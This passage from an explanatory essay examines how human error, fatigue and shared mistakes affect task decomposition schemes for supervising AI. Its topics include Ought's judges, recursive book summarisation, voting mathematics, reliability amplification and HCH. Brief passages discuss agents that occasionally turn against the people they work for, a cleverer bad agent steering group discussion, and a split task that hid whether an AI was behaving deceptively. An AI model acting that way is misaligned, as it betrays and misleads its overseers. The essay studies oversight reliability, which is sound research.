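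Twelve true claims failed, and mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and arguments contributed substantially to eight of these failures. In six cases, the evidence was too indirect to fit into a few short quotes. For example, a reviewer might spend two paragraphs describing the scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word.

### Did the judges get worse as they went on?

Some of Ought's judges probably judged long runs of questions. The write-up names nine participants who contributed many hours, and many people judged several steps of the same argument. But the write-up contains no analysis of how the judgments changed with a judge's experience or time at work.

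Tiredness is a poor explanation for the false claims that passed. Under the settings Ought used to study mistakes, a claim passed only if every step did, and a step with seven judges passed only if at least five rated it above 50%. A few tired judges couldn't have caused that unless most of the others had made the same mistake or drifted in the same direction. Complicated steps and missing evidence would mislead fresh judges too.

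Fatigue could have contributed to the failure of some true claims, because two doubtful judges out of seven on a single step could be enough to reject an argument. But Ought found other problems with the arguments.

Ought released all the arguments, judgments and written explanations as a data file. To analyze how judgments changed over each person's run of work, one would also need to know who made each judgment and when. If the file includes both, the 1,896 judgments at depths 1 and 2 would make a useful small test. If judges were on the right side of 50% about 60% of the time, and their judgments were independent, comparing the early and late halves of each person's work could reveal a fall of about six percentage points in that rate. The analysis would have to allow for differences in difficulty between steps and for Ought's slight revisions to the instructions during the experiment.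 The explanations might also help, since a judge who was losing interest would probably write less.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

The judges received arguments that had already been split up, but participants in an earlier experiment had to divide the work themselves. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes how 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from the website Project Euler between September and November 2018. One of the simpler puzzles was to find the number of ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers.

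The first player had ten minutes to read the puzzle, make notes in a shared document and start writing code. The next player, who had seen none of this, then took over for ten minutes, and so on until someone found the answer. Players started 40 puzzles and solved four.

The players didn't spend much time on most of the puzzles, so this result isn't clearly a failure. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, and a player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Only 25 of the 40 puzzles had more than five players, and many of the other 15 may have gone unsolved mainly because too few people took a turn. Goldhaber and Evans conclude that the relay was probably less efficient than working alone, at least with inexperienced players, but note that they didn't make a rigorous comparison.

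The results on individual puzzles are more informative than the total. On one called Prize Strings, players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer. On another, A Scoop of Blancmange, the final answer after 13 attempts was wrong by only about one part in a hundred million. The longest chain had 41 players, who together spent almost seven hours on one puzzle. They made substantial progress, but one line of code set the first digit of a number incorrectly. Nobody found the error, because the ten minutes each player had was hardly enough to understand the program, let alone debug it.

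One player, commenting on the write-up, recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step and sometimes using the whole turn to read. The player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a job that didn't require understanding the rest of the puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

A simple formula shows how expensive reading can be. If a puzzle needs W minutes of useful work and each player spends r minutes catching up, then:

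total time = 10 × W / (10 − r)

If a problem takes an hour of useful work and each player spends seven minutes of a ten-minute turn reading, the relay takes 200 minutes. With nine minutes of reading it takes ten hours, and with ten it never finishes. Longer turns help a great deal. With 30-minute turns and seven minutes of reading, three players could do the same hour of work.

Notes also tend to grow, so later players have more to read and less time to contribute. Progress per turn would fall, as it does when someone gets tired, even though every player was fresh. Some players slowed this down by labeling their notes so that others could skip the irrelevant parts, and some by spending a turn tidying the document and listing the next steps.

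In 2019 Ought turned to Mosaic, a web app in which users built trees of separate subquestions, as Stuhlmüller had proposed. Ought lists it as a prototype that also had pointers, which let people refer to a piece of text without opening it. Mosaic removed the ten-page document, but users still had to do the hardest part of the relay, which was finding subquestions that someone else could answer without knowing the background.

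### Summarising novels from summaries

OpenAI avoided that difficulty by splitting the work mechanically. Language models in 2021 could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, far less than a novel. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues therefore cut each book into about 200 passages and summarised each one. They then joined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, summarised each group, and repeated this until a single summary covered the book. Later models can read a whole novel at once, but the project is still one of the largest examples of people supervising the pieces of a task.

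Labelers worked on a sample of the pieces, either writing a summary or choosing the better of two written by models, and models summarized the rest. Labelers needed about 2.5 minutes to read a short passage, 4 minutes to summarize it and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. Reading a whole book took over 12 hours, and summarizing it took over an hour more.

If people had written every summary in the tree, the 200 passages would have taken about 22 hours and the higher levels about five more. That is twice as long as one person would need to read and summarise the book. The advantage of splitting was that OpenAI could train a model on a single piece without paying anyone to read the whole book.

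The working conditions were better than in most labeling jobs. OpenAI paid by the hour, gave labelers extensive training materials and talked to them frequently. A second labeler often gave detailed feedback, and the original labeler could reply.

For the final test, two labelers read each of 40 new books and rated summaries of it. They agreed nearly 80% of the time about which of two model-written summaries was better, a chance-corrected score of about 0.6. If one summary in each pair was better and the labelers made independent mistakes, each labeler was right about 89% of the time.

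Agreement was lower when labelers judged a summary of other summaries and found the underlying ones incoherent. Wu and colleagues don't give figures for this or analyse agreement over time. But labeling began with short passages and later moved on to summaries of summaries, where the material was often worse. Agreement could therefore have fallen over the project even if no labeler became less careful.

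At OpenAI, Wu and colleagues briefly asked people to write several summaries of the same passage, but stopped because they feared that summaries written in quick succession would be too similar. Having one person work through neighbouring passages in a row was more successful and saved reading time. It also gave labelers more of the story than the model had, so their task was no longer quite the same as the model's.

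The finished summaries often read like lists of events. More than 5% of those from the best model scored six out of seven, but the average was well below that of human-written summaries. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than any of the pieces. One reason is that labelers compared each summary only with the text directly below it in the tree. If that text was a faulty summary, a faithful summary of it would still get a good score.

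Splitting the book into passages caused other mistakes. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A slow build-up of love or resentment can also be lost, because each detail is too minor to be included in its chapter's summary. More alert labelers couldn't have fixed these mistakes without seeing more of the book.

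### When one person does all the pieces

Splitting a task and handing the pieces to other people are separate changes. Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015), in *Break It Down*, tested splitting without any handover. Their 110 crowdworkers each did one kind of task, both whole and in pieces:

- **Arithmetic:** adding up ten prices on a receipt, or adding one price at a time to a running total.
- **Sorting:** putting seven lines of numbers in order by how many odd numbers they contained, or comparing two lines at a time.
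- **Transcription:** typing out 30 seconds of an audiobook, or doing it in five short clips.

People made fewer mistakes on all three tasks when they were given the pieces. On the receipts, the error rate fell from about 10% to 5% in the fitted model. One likely reason is that people no longer had to keep the total in their heads. They also found the pieces easier, and 77% preferred them.

Splitting the work into pieces made it slower, though. A whole receipt took about 55 seconds, and splitting it added 42 seconds according to the paper's text or 19 according to its regression table. Transcription hardly slowed down, probably because people already paused the recording to type it in parts.

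Cheng and colleagues also interrupted people with sums about every ten seconds. This slowed them down on whole tasks but not noticeably on pieces, though the evidence for a difference is weak (p = 0.10). The interruptions had no significant effect on mistakes on whole tasks or pieces.

Smaller steps might help someone stay accurate during a long run, because they require less memory and feel easier, but they also make the run longer. The experiment can't show which effect is larger, since each person did only four tasks plus a practice one, in under half an hour. Its tasks were also unusually easy to split because a running total, unlike a half-finished program, contains everything needed for the next step.

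Splitting can also make labeling simpler. Gandhi and Strubell (2026), in *Task Decomposition for Efficient Annotation*, argue that annotators should find the important things in a text before describing them. Suppose an annotator must mark which words in a ten-word sentence are names, and whether each name is a person, a place, a company or a product. Doing both at once allows 5^10, or about 9.8 million, possible labelings. Marking only the names allows 1,024, and if there are three names, sorting them into the four types adds 64. Nobody considers millions of options, so the real reduction in work must be far smaller. The two decisions can also depend on each other, because whether "Apple" is a name may depend on whether it means the company.

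The results of a larger crowdsourcing experiment are hard to interpret. In *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (2025), 555 people sorted 1,000 app reviews by the aspect of app quality each review was about. They were 55% accurate when they chose from all the aspects at once. When the choice was split into two steps, they were 63% accurate on one step and 72% on the other, but each step offered fewer options, which makes a correct guess more likely. If a review had to go through both steps and the mistakes were independent, 45% of the final labels would be right, which is worse than the 55% without splitting.

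### Letting a model do the splitting

In recent experiments, a language model has often divided up the question. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI, to split difficult questions into about nine subtasks each. The model answered the subtasks, and workers from Prolific filled in those on which it was less than 80% confident and could change its other answers. The model then combined the subtask answers into a final answer.

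The results varied with the type of question. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on questions that required a web search, by 18 on very hard academic questions and by 25 on questions about long texts. It didn't change on three tests of spotting deception, and it fell by 41.7 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

These figures come from very few questions. People worked only on the questions the model was least confident about, roughly 10% to 20% of each set, and Xu and colleagues held back some of those to tune their methods. The fall on GPQA is probably five questions out of twelve. The workers also weren't scientists, so they may have had little to contribute to technical subtasks.

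The gain on long texts provides almost no evidence about human work, because the model passed only one subtask in 200 to a person. The smaller gain on the search questions is better evidence that people can help with subtasks, because people received nearly half of the subtasks on those questions.

The deception tests failed because the subtasks left out the original question, which was whether an AI system was behaving suspiciously. When a conversation was about gardening, for instance, the model produced subtasks about gardening advice. Workers could have answered every subtask correctly and still missed the deception, however alert they were. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) says the purpose of the evaluation disappeared when the task was split, and leaves open which tasks can be split without such a loss.

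Adding people to a process that includes a model also doesn't automatically improve it. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), 233 participants checked facts with AI advice, and some of them worked through explicit steps. Overall, participants averaged 66% accuracy, while the AI alone reached 70%. That average includes people who didn't see the steps, so it doesn't show whether the steps helped.

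### Is splitting itself the problem?

Some AI safety researchers think these failures were predictable and better workers wouldn't prevent them. Companies have long had strong reasons to divide up mental work, yet their employees still spend much of the day explaining things to each other. A fault in one part of a product is sometimes easiest to fix by changing a different part, but only someone who understands both parts will think of that. The relay players were volunteers who wanted to help, but they still couldn't read ten pages of notes in ten minutes.

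The critics also point out that a method for supervising AI would have to handle nearly everything that comes up, so finding many problems that split well isn't enough. One important subproblem that can't be split could spoil the result. Bad answers might even have an advantage, because if persuasive answers are more likely than correct ones to move up the tree, a larger tree has more chances to produce something persuasive and wrong. Ought's judges accepted several false claims because of well-chosen quotes, which makes this worry more concrete.

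Defenders reply that the experiments were too small to show much. Ought's trees had at most two layers, and the average relay player took fewer than three turns, which is little time to learn how to leave useful notes. Goldhaber and Evans think players might have developed better strategies with experience. Ought expected deeper trees, better instructions and written rebuttals to improve its results. Copies of one person or model would also have some advantages over strangers, since they would share habits and could agree once on a way of working and use it everywhere.

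Both sides can explain the same results, because nobody has tested a trained team with large trees and enough time. The reply about tree size is weaker than the reply about training. Adding a layer to Ought's arguments brought no clear improvement, and deeper trees would give judges more chances to reject a true claim by mistake. Training addresses problems that participants described, such as messy notes and unclear instructions.

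*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that splitting a problem helps as long as people can judge each piece correctly more easily than the whole. This is a more useful test than whether the problem can be split at all. Experts may still disagree about some pieces, such as how much a particular experiment reveals about whether an AI system is scheming. By this test, splitting clearly worked for the running total on a receipt, but it failed for many steps in Ought's arguments, because judging whether four subclaims support a claim can be as subtle as reading the review.

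Training would also rely on regulars who come back for hundreds or thousands of steps. Their stamina would matter much more than it did in the relay, where the average player worked for less than half an hour.

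## How do small lapses add up when many answers are combined?

If a result requires 100 small answers to all be right, a fall in accuracy from 98% to 97% cuts the chance of success from 13% to 5%. Asking three people each question makes up for most of this drop, as long as they make different mistakes. It helps much less if tired people make the same mistakes, and the studies of long sessions don't show how often that happens.

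### A hundred answers that must all be right

In an ordinary dataset, a one-point fall is easy to ignore. Out of 10,000 labels, 300 would be wrong instead of 200, and a model trained on them would probably turn out much the same. In a tree of questions like the one for 37 × 24, a single wrong answer can spoil the result. If each of n answers has the same chance e of being wrong, and mistakes happen independently:

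chance that the whole tree is right = (1 − e)^n

With 100 answers, an error rate of 2% gives 0.98^100, or 13%, and an error rate of 3% gives 0.97^100, or 5%.

These figures depend on the mistakes being scattered at random. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a mathematical study of how to combine unreliable problem-solvers, gives limits that hold without that assumption. The tree can't be more reliable than its least reliable answer, and its chance of failure can't exceed the sum of the separate error rates. For 100 answers, each with a 2% error rate, the tree's reliability could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

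For the same average error rate, mistakes spoil fewer trees when they come in clumps. Suppose ten people answer ten questions each. Each person has a one in ten chance of a lapse that lasts for all ten questions and makes 20% of their answers wrong, and people who don't lapse make no mistakes. The average error rate is still 2%, but the whole tree is right 39% of the time, compared with 13% when errors are independent. The photograph sorters whose accuracy suddenly collapsed were more like these people than like workers who make occasional random slips, so 13% may be too pessimistic.

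### Asking three people

Majority voting means asking several people the same question and keeping the most common answer. With three people and two possible answers, the vote goes wrong if exactly two people are wrong, which has a chance of 3e²(1 − e), or if all three are, which has a chance of e³. Together:

error after voting = 3e² − 2e³

Taking the majority of three independent answers to each question cuts a 2% error rate to 0.12% and a 3% error rate to 0.26%. A tree that needs all 100 of its answers to be right is then correct 89% of the time in the first case and 77% in the second.

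Collecting answers to each question until one is two votes ahead works better than always collecting three, and needs fewer answers on average. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested a similar rule by having a small language model solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with 20 disks. The solution takes just over a million moves, and a system that gets 1% of moves wrong would fail after about 100 on average. For each move, the researchers collected answers until one was three votes ahead, and the system finished without an error. By their formula, a two-vote lead would make the tree of 100 answers right 91% of the time if 3% of individual answers were wrong. It would take about 2.1 answers per question on average.

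Voting also makes the runs longer. With three votes per question, five regulars who share a tree of 500 questions would each answer 300 instead of 100. A project that adds votes to make up for tiredness may therefore tire its labelers more, unless it also hires more people.

### Mistakes that people share

A shared error is one that several workers tend to make on the same item, so that voting does not remove it. Suppose the 3% error rate consists of 2% that strikes each person independently and 1% that strikes all three at once. Voting cuts the independent part to 0.12% but leaves the shared part alone:

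0.99^100 × 0.9988^100 ≈ 0.37 × 0.89 ≈ 0.33

The whole tree is right only about 33% of the time, compared with 77% when all the errors are independent. Adding voters can't raise the 33% figure above 37%.

| Error per answer | One person | Majority of three | Lead of two votes | Unlimited voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, independent | 13% | 89% | 96% | 100% |
| 3%, independent | 5% | 77% | 91% | 100% |
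| 2% independent and 1% shared | 5% | 33% | 35% | 37% |

Researchers often describe shared error with a single number, the average correlation ρ between two voters' mistakes. A formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) implies that the average of N correlated votes is only as steady as the average of this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

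In the example, the average correlation ρ is about 0.33, so even an unlimited crowd is equivalent to only about three independent voters. Even that overstates the crowd's accuracy, because three independent voters would get the tree right 77% of the time and this crowd gets it right 37% of the time. The average correlation can be the same whether the shared mistakes are spread thinly across many questions or concentrated on a few that nearly everyone gets wrong.

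*A Design Calculus for δ-margin Majority Voting* (2021) tested milder correlation with simulated workers who were each right 75% of the time. Voting continued until one answer was three votes ahead. With independent votes, the result was right about 96% of the time. When each vote had a 10% chance of repeating the previous one, accuracy fell by about two points, and with a 30% chance it fell by about eight. Many datasets could tolerate those losses, but in a tree of ten such questions, the chance of getting everything right would fall from 69% to 56% and then to 29%. Correlated votes also reached the required lead sooner, so a manager could mistake the fast agreement for a sign of quality.

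People can make mistakes on the same cases even if they never talk to each other. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program to decide whether radar reflections came from a threat. The instructors told the students not to discuss the project. In a million tests, 23 of the 27 programs were right more than 99.9% of the time and the other four more than 99%. Yet on some tests eight programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, the chance of this happening even once would have been less than one in a billion.

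The student programmers weren't tired, as far as anyone knows. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and the students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had troubled them. Labeling tasks also vary in difficulty. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) found that some tasks in the logs of Microsoft's internal crowdsourcing platform were much harder than others. So workers will share some errors even when they are fresh, and how much tiredness adds is still an open question.

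Workers who consult chatbots probably share even more errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), language models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

### Would tired people make the same mistakes?

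How small lapses add up depends on how tiredness affects the labelers. If it makes them press the wrong key now and then, their mistakes will fall on different items and voting will remove most of them. But tired labelers who want to save effort tend to pick the default label or skip the most laborious check. Because they have the same default and the same checks, their mistakes will tend to fall on the same items, and voting will remove fewer of them.

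Suppose one product review in 40 is sarcastic. Fresh annotators misread 20% of the sarcastic reviews and tired ones misread 60%, while both misread about 1.5% of the rest. Tiredness then raises the overall error rate from 2% to 3%, as before. But with three votes per review, the chance of getting all 100 reviews right falls from 72% to 18%.

Adding voters makes the effect of small lapses worse. Aksu proves that voting helps only where each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and tired annotators are more likely to be wrong on sarcastic reviews. With 15 voters, fresh annotators would get all 100 reviews right 99% of the time, while tired annotators would do so 14% of the time.

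A project could reduce the problem by ensuring that at most one of three voters is near the end of a session. The vote would then be wrong on 23% of the sarcastic reviews, compared with 65% when all three are tired.

To find out whether real workers behave like this, a researcher would have to count the items that two people both got wrong. Meyerson and colleagues made a similar count for their language model. If its errors had been independent, they would have expected the first two votes to both be wrong on at most one or two of the million moves. The actual number was much higher when they accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. It fell when they discarded badly formatted answers instead.

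For human workers, the comparison would be between pairs who were both early in a session and pairs who were both late, on the same gold items. In the sarcasm example, two fresh workers would both be wrong on about 12 of 10,000 reviews, and two tired workers on about 92. If tiredness instead raised the chance of error on every review by one percentage point, the two tired workers would both be wrong on only about 17. Either way, each worker's error rate would rise from 2% to 3%, so individual accuracy figures could not distinguish the two cases.

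As a further check, a researcher could compare pairs of tired workers with pairs of one tired and one fresh worker. If tired workers have drifted to the same shortcut, two tired workers should share more errors than a mixed pair. The researcher would need to give each worker the gold items in a separate random order and include enough hard ones, because two workers would rarely both get an obvious item wrong.

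The published CIFAR-10H data might allow a first attempt at answering this question, because several workers labeled each photograph. But the quality of their labels declined so little on average that there may not be much of an effect to find.

### When judges become lenient

So far all errors have counted equally, but in some designs the direction of the errors matters more than their number. Ought's rule accepted an argument only if every step passed, so one rejected step was enough to reject a false claim. If tired judges lean towards "acceptable", as Bing's judges and the tweet annotators seemed to, they will reject fewer steps, and a rule like Ought's will accept more false claims.

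Suppose there are 200 arguments of ten steps each. Half are sound, and the other half each have exactly one flawed step. One judge assesses each step.

| | Fresh judges | Tired judges |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed steps rejected | 80% | 60% |
| Sound steps wrongly rejected | 2% | 1% |
| All judgments that are correct | 97% | 97% |
| Sound arguments accepted | 82% | 90% |
| Flawed arguments accepted | 17% | 37% |

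The tired judges miss 20 more flawed steps but wrongly reject 19 fewer sound ones, so their accuracy hardly changes. Gold items with the same mix of sound and flawed steps would show no decline. Yet more than twice as many flawed arguments pass. An employer would have to track accuracy on flawed steps separately to notice the problem.

The drift in this example is larger than any that has been measured. The tweet annotators were roughly a tenth less likely to call the last tweet in a batch hateful than the first. If judges rejected a tenth fewer flawed steps and nothing else changed, the share of flawed arguments accepted would rise from 17% to 23%.

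Ought also relied on few rejections. The experimenters took the 25th percentile of the judges' estimates for each step, then found the lowest of these figures in each argument. This lowest figure was below 25% for nine of the 25 false claims and only one of the 24 true ones. If a few judges had been more generous on those nine steps, much of the difference could have disappeared.

Letting any one of three judges veto a step gives more protection against flawed arguments than a majority vote. In the example, tired judges with a veto would accept only about 5% of the flawed arguments, but also only 74% of the sound ones. Fresh judges would accept only 55% of the sound ones. A veto also fails if tiredness makes all three judges skip the same check, because at least one of them has to notice the flaw.

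### Do all the answers have to be right?

A factored cognition tree in which all 100 answers must be right is the worst case. Many answers don't affect the result. If only 20 of the 100 matter, the tree is right 67% of the time with a 2% error rate per answer and 54% of the time with a 3% rate. Ought's deeper arguments averaged 4.2 steps, and an argument of that length would be right 92% and 88% of the time at the same error rates.

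An error in one answer matters little when that answer is averaged with several others. Someone estimating the cost of a transit system might average the costs of ten comparable projects, each estimated by a different person. If one estimate is 20% too high, it raises the average by only about 2%. Averaging protects less against errors that the estimates share. If all ten people are tired and forget to include the cost of disruption, the average will be too low by about as much as each estimate.

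People can also check an answer without repeating the work. An old method for checking multiplication, called casting out nines, is to add up the digits of each number until one digit is left. For 37 × 24, 37 becomes 1 and 24 becomes 6, so the digits of the product should come to 1 × 6, or 6. The digits of the right answer, 888, do come to 6, but those of 884, the careless answer from the earlier example, come to 2, which shows that it is wrong.

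Aksu gives a formula for how much a check like this helps, if rejected answers go back to be done again:

odds of being right after the check = odds before × (chance that a right answer passes / chance that a wrong answer passes)

A correct product always passes the digit-sum check, and a wrong one passes about one time in nine. Passing therefore multiplies the odds that a product is correct by about nine, which cuts a 3% error rate to 0.34% among products that pass. That is nearly as good as taking the majority of three votes. The check can also catch a mistake that everyone makes, unless the mistake leaves the digit sum unchanged, as swapping two digits does.

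But checking is repetitive work too. If a tired checker does the sum half the time and otherwise just approves the answer, a wrong answer passes 56% of the time. The check then multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only 1.8, and the error rate falls only to 1.7%. A tree of 100 answers would be right 18% of the time with this checker, compared with 71% if the checker always did the sum. Having a computer do the checks would avoid this problem where the question allows it.

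The person or program combining the answers can also give some workers more weight. Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019), in *Truth Inference at Scale*, weight each worker by roughly the inverse of their error rate. Suppose two people have each labeled 100 items, and one differs from the estimated answers on two and the other on ten. With a typical setting, their weights would be about 34 and 9, so the better worker could outvote three people like the other. But the gain over majority voting is usually small. On datasets with at least five labels per item and mostly good workers, majority voting beat most of the more complicated methods.

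Weighting also works less well when workers tire, because many methods assume that each person's reliability is constant. *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers* (2012) set out to remove that assumption. A harder problem is that the one annotator who still notices sarcasm will look unreliable, as with scoring against the majority, and will then lose influence as well.

*Exploiting Worker Correlation for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019) presents another method that allows for correlated workers. It had the highest average accuracy of the ten methods compared on 17 real datasets. A method like this can avoid treating three similar votes as three separate pieces of evidence, but it can't recover the right answer to a question that everyone gets wrong in the same way.

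If hard questions can be identified in advance, the simplest remedy may be to give them to good workers. *How Many Workers to Ask?* found that these workers had a clear advantage on difficult tasks, and recommends favouring them for those tasks while using everyone for easy ones. Similarly, a project could allow for tiredness by putting hard questions early in a session, after a short warm-up.

### Reliability amplification

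Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed amplification, recognised in 2016 that combining many decisions makes a system more powerful but also less reliable. If a result depends on ten decisions and each has a 1% chance of being bad, the result has nearly a 10% chance of being bad. He proposed reliability amplification, which would combine several decision-makers into one that fails less often than any of them.

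In the simplest version:

1. The system draws three agents at random.
2. They discuss the problem, and each proposes an action.
3. Each agent votes for all the proposals it approves of.
4. The system picks the proposal with the most approvals, choosing at random if there is a tie.

Christiano is mainly concerned with "bad" agents that occasionally turn against the people they work for, which is much worse than an arithmetic slip. If each agent has a 1% chance of being bad, exactly one of the three will be bad about 2.9% of the time, and two or more about 0.03% of the time, so most of the danger comes from having a single bad agent. If the group then chose a proposal at random, the overall failure rate would still be 1%. If the two good agents could recognise each other's proposals well enough that the group picked the bad one only a tenth of the time, the rate would fall to about 0.3%.

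Combining answers is harder when good agents may disagree than when they are taking a majority vote on an arithmetic problem. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks one of the hundred at random. Unless the agents can recognise good answers other than their own, combining their answers can't reduce the 1% failure rate. In a series of decisions, each agent may also have its own plan, and choosing one agent's first step can commit the group to a plan that the others don't understand. The agents therefore have to agree on a plan that any of them could continue. That discussion takes time away from the problem, and a bad agent that is much cleverer than the others may be able to steer it.

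Christiano would alternate the two kinds of amplification, one to add ability and the other to restore reliability. Whether this works depends on the starting error rate. Suppose each round of splitting combines ten decisions and is followed by a perfect three-way vote. An error rate of 0.1% rises to 1% after the splitting, and the vote reduces it to 0.03%, lower than where it started. An error rate of 1% rises to almost 10%, and the vote reduces it only to 2.6%. After the next round it is 13%. The break-even point is about one error in 300. Ordinary labeling error rates of 2% or 3% are well above that, though more votes per question would raise the limit.

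The calculation also assumes that the three agents fail independently. If a tenth of the failures are shared, voting can at best cut the error rate by a factor of ten, and splitting the next problem into ten decisions cancels that gain. Voting would not help three identical agents that always answer a question the same way.

Christiano treats questions that most agents would fail on as a separate problem, called security amplification. Christiano suggested breaking up the input so that no agent sees a whole misleading question, but later concluded that this would not be enough by itself. Tiredness could contribute to either problem. A worker's brief loss of concentration is the sort of random failure that reliability amplification is meant to fix. But if most tired workers fall into a habit of approving whatever looks normal, they would tend to fail on the same questions, and a vote among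 them would produce the wrong answer.

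## Does the decline reach idealised copies, or models trained on the answers?

A copy of a person that answers one question and then disappears can't get tired from earlier questions. It can still take shortcuts, and it is only as alert as the person was when copied. Models trained on people's answers tend to smooth out random slips but learn mistakes the answers share. Language models that replace human labelers don't get tired either, but their answers often depend on what else is in the prompt.

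### The case for fresh copies

HCH seems to avoid this decline entirely. Answers get worse because one person has already done a lot of similar work. In an HCH tree, every question goes to a new copy that has done none, so tiredness can't build up, however large the tree is.

In Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), the person at the top of the tree is Hugh, and everyone else is a copy of him. Christiano knows of no better way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he admits the idea has plenty of problems.

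The argument is right that tiredness doesn't carry over from one question to the next, since the billionth copy is as fresh as the first. But copying also removes the benefits of practice. The street-scene annotators at Quality Match disagreed with the majority less after an hour and a half than when they started. If Hugh resembles them and is copied when he has just sat down, every copy in the tree will lack that practice. In a thought experiment this is easy to fix by copying Hugh after he has practiced for an hour or so.

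### Shortcuts on the first question

Many unreliable answers are not caused by long runs. Crowdworkers who saw only 200 items per round still changed a quarter of their answers to disputed items after two weeks. When people scored translations, the previous score influenced them most early in a batch.

Perfect copies would hide this inconsistency without removing it. Suppose Hugh would call a borderline comment offensive on three days out of four. A copy made on a day when he would call it inoffensive would give that answer every time. Its answers would look consistent, but they would still depend on the day the copy was made.

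HCH also adds a new shortcut, which is to delegate too many questions. A commenter on Christiano's post points out that if Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the result is an infinite tower of copies that never does any work. The usual remedy is for Hugh to answer easy questions directly and pass on only questions that are smaller than the one he received. But a person who finds the work dull and has unlimited helpers would still be tempted to delegate too much. Ought's version of the thought experiment assumes that the copies are as motivated as the original, which doesn't solve the problem if the original is bored.

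### How long does each copy work?

Christiano's definition sets no time limit, so a single copy could still have a long and tiring job. One reader asked what a tree with ten levels could do if each person had one day to think and could ask ten questions. Christiano guessed that such a tree might be roughly enough to get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if the copies could pass each other references to stored material. The reader doubted this, since one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus.

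Such a tree has about 1.1 billion copies, which together think for about three million years. The copies don't pass tiredness on to each other, but each works a full day, much longer than the sessions in most of the labeling studies.

Shorter time limits don't necessarily prevent long runs either. If a copy in Ought's fifteen-minute thought experiment delegated all 100 tasks, it would have at most nine seconds to read each answer, which is about the pace of a labeler sorting product reviews.

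Some versions of HCH let Hugh send follow-up questions to the same copy, which remembers the earlier ones. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a setup in which each message produces a new saved state of the copy, and Hugh can return to any of them. A copy that has answered 50 follow-ups has had a long session, but Hugh could continue from its state before the first one.

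Real people can't be saved and restored in this way. Ought therefore suggests giving different messages to different workers and relying on written notes to bring each one up to date. It also suggests storing answers, so that nobody has to answer the same question twice. This shortens everyone's run, but a mistake in a stored answer is repeated every time the answer is reused. Suppose a question comes up 1,000 times in a large tree. If workers answer it separately with a 3% error rate, about 30 of the answers will be wrong, whereas reusing one worker's answer carries a 3% chance that all 1,000 will be wrong.

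### Copying a tired person

If Hugh was tired at the moment of copying, every copy in the tree is tired in the same way. A real workforce usually includes some people who have just started and others who are about to go home, so a fresh worker can correct or outvote a tired one. In HCH, if Hugh is too tired to do a check, every copy that needs to do it will skip it, and the copies can't outvote one another because they are identical.

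Christiano allows for this only in general terms. He hopes that practical versions of HCH would reflect the person's enlightened judgment, at least when the person is "suitably prudent and wise". A prudent person would presumably refuse to be copied at the end of a long shift. But habits are harder to notice than tiredness, and a person who has spent years approving whatever looks normal may feel alert.

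Identical copies do have the advantage of being easy to test. A researcher could give each of 10,000 copies a different gold item, without tiring any of them, and measure Hugh's error rate to within a fraction of a percentage point. If the rate was too high, the researcher could let Hugh sleep and repeat the test. With real workers, a test that long would cause some of the tiredness it was meant to measure.

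The fresh-copy argument shows that the quality of judgments in HCH doesn't decline from one copy to the next. It doesn't show that the answers are good, or that a model trained to approximate HCH would also avoid the decline.

### What a model learns from early and late answers

Nobody can copy a person perfectly, so Christiano also defines versions that can be built. In one, a model predicts what a person would say after consulting the model itself. The model has to learn from the answers of a real person, who works in sessions, so some answers come early in a session and some come late.

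Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work out what happens when a model learns from such a mixture. Developers usually treat each label as a noisy sign of one fixed preference. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk instead let the preference depend on the rater's state, s, which might be alert, tired or distressed:

chance of preferring A to B in state s = σ(score of A in state s − score of B in state s)

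learned preference = average of these chances over all the states in the data

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability, so equal scores give 50%. If there are only two states, normal and shifted, the average simplifies to:

learned preference = p₀ + f × δ

Here p₀ is the chance that a rater in the normal state prefers A, f is the share of labels that raters gave in the shifted state, and δ is how much the shifted state changes that chance. In one of the paper's examples, raters give 20% of labels in a state that makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer A. The learned preference then moves by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%.

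Collecting more labels doesn't remove this shift. With 100 labels on evenly matched pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, which hides a 3-point shift. With 10,000 labels, the margin falls to about one point but the shift is still 3, so the model learns it more precisely.

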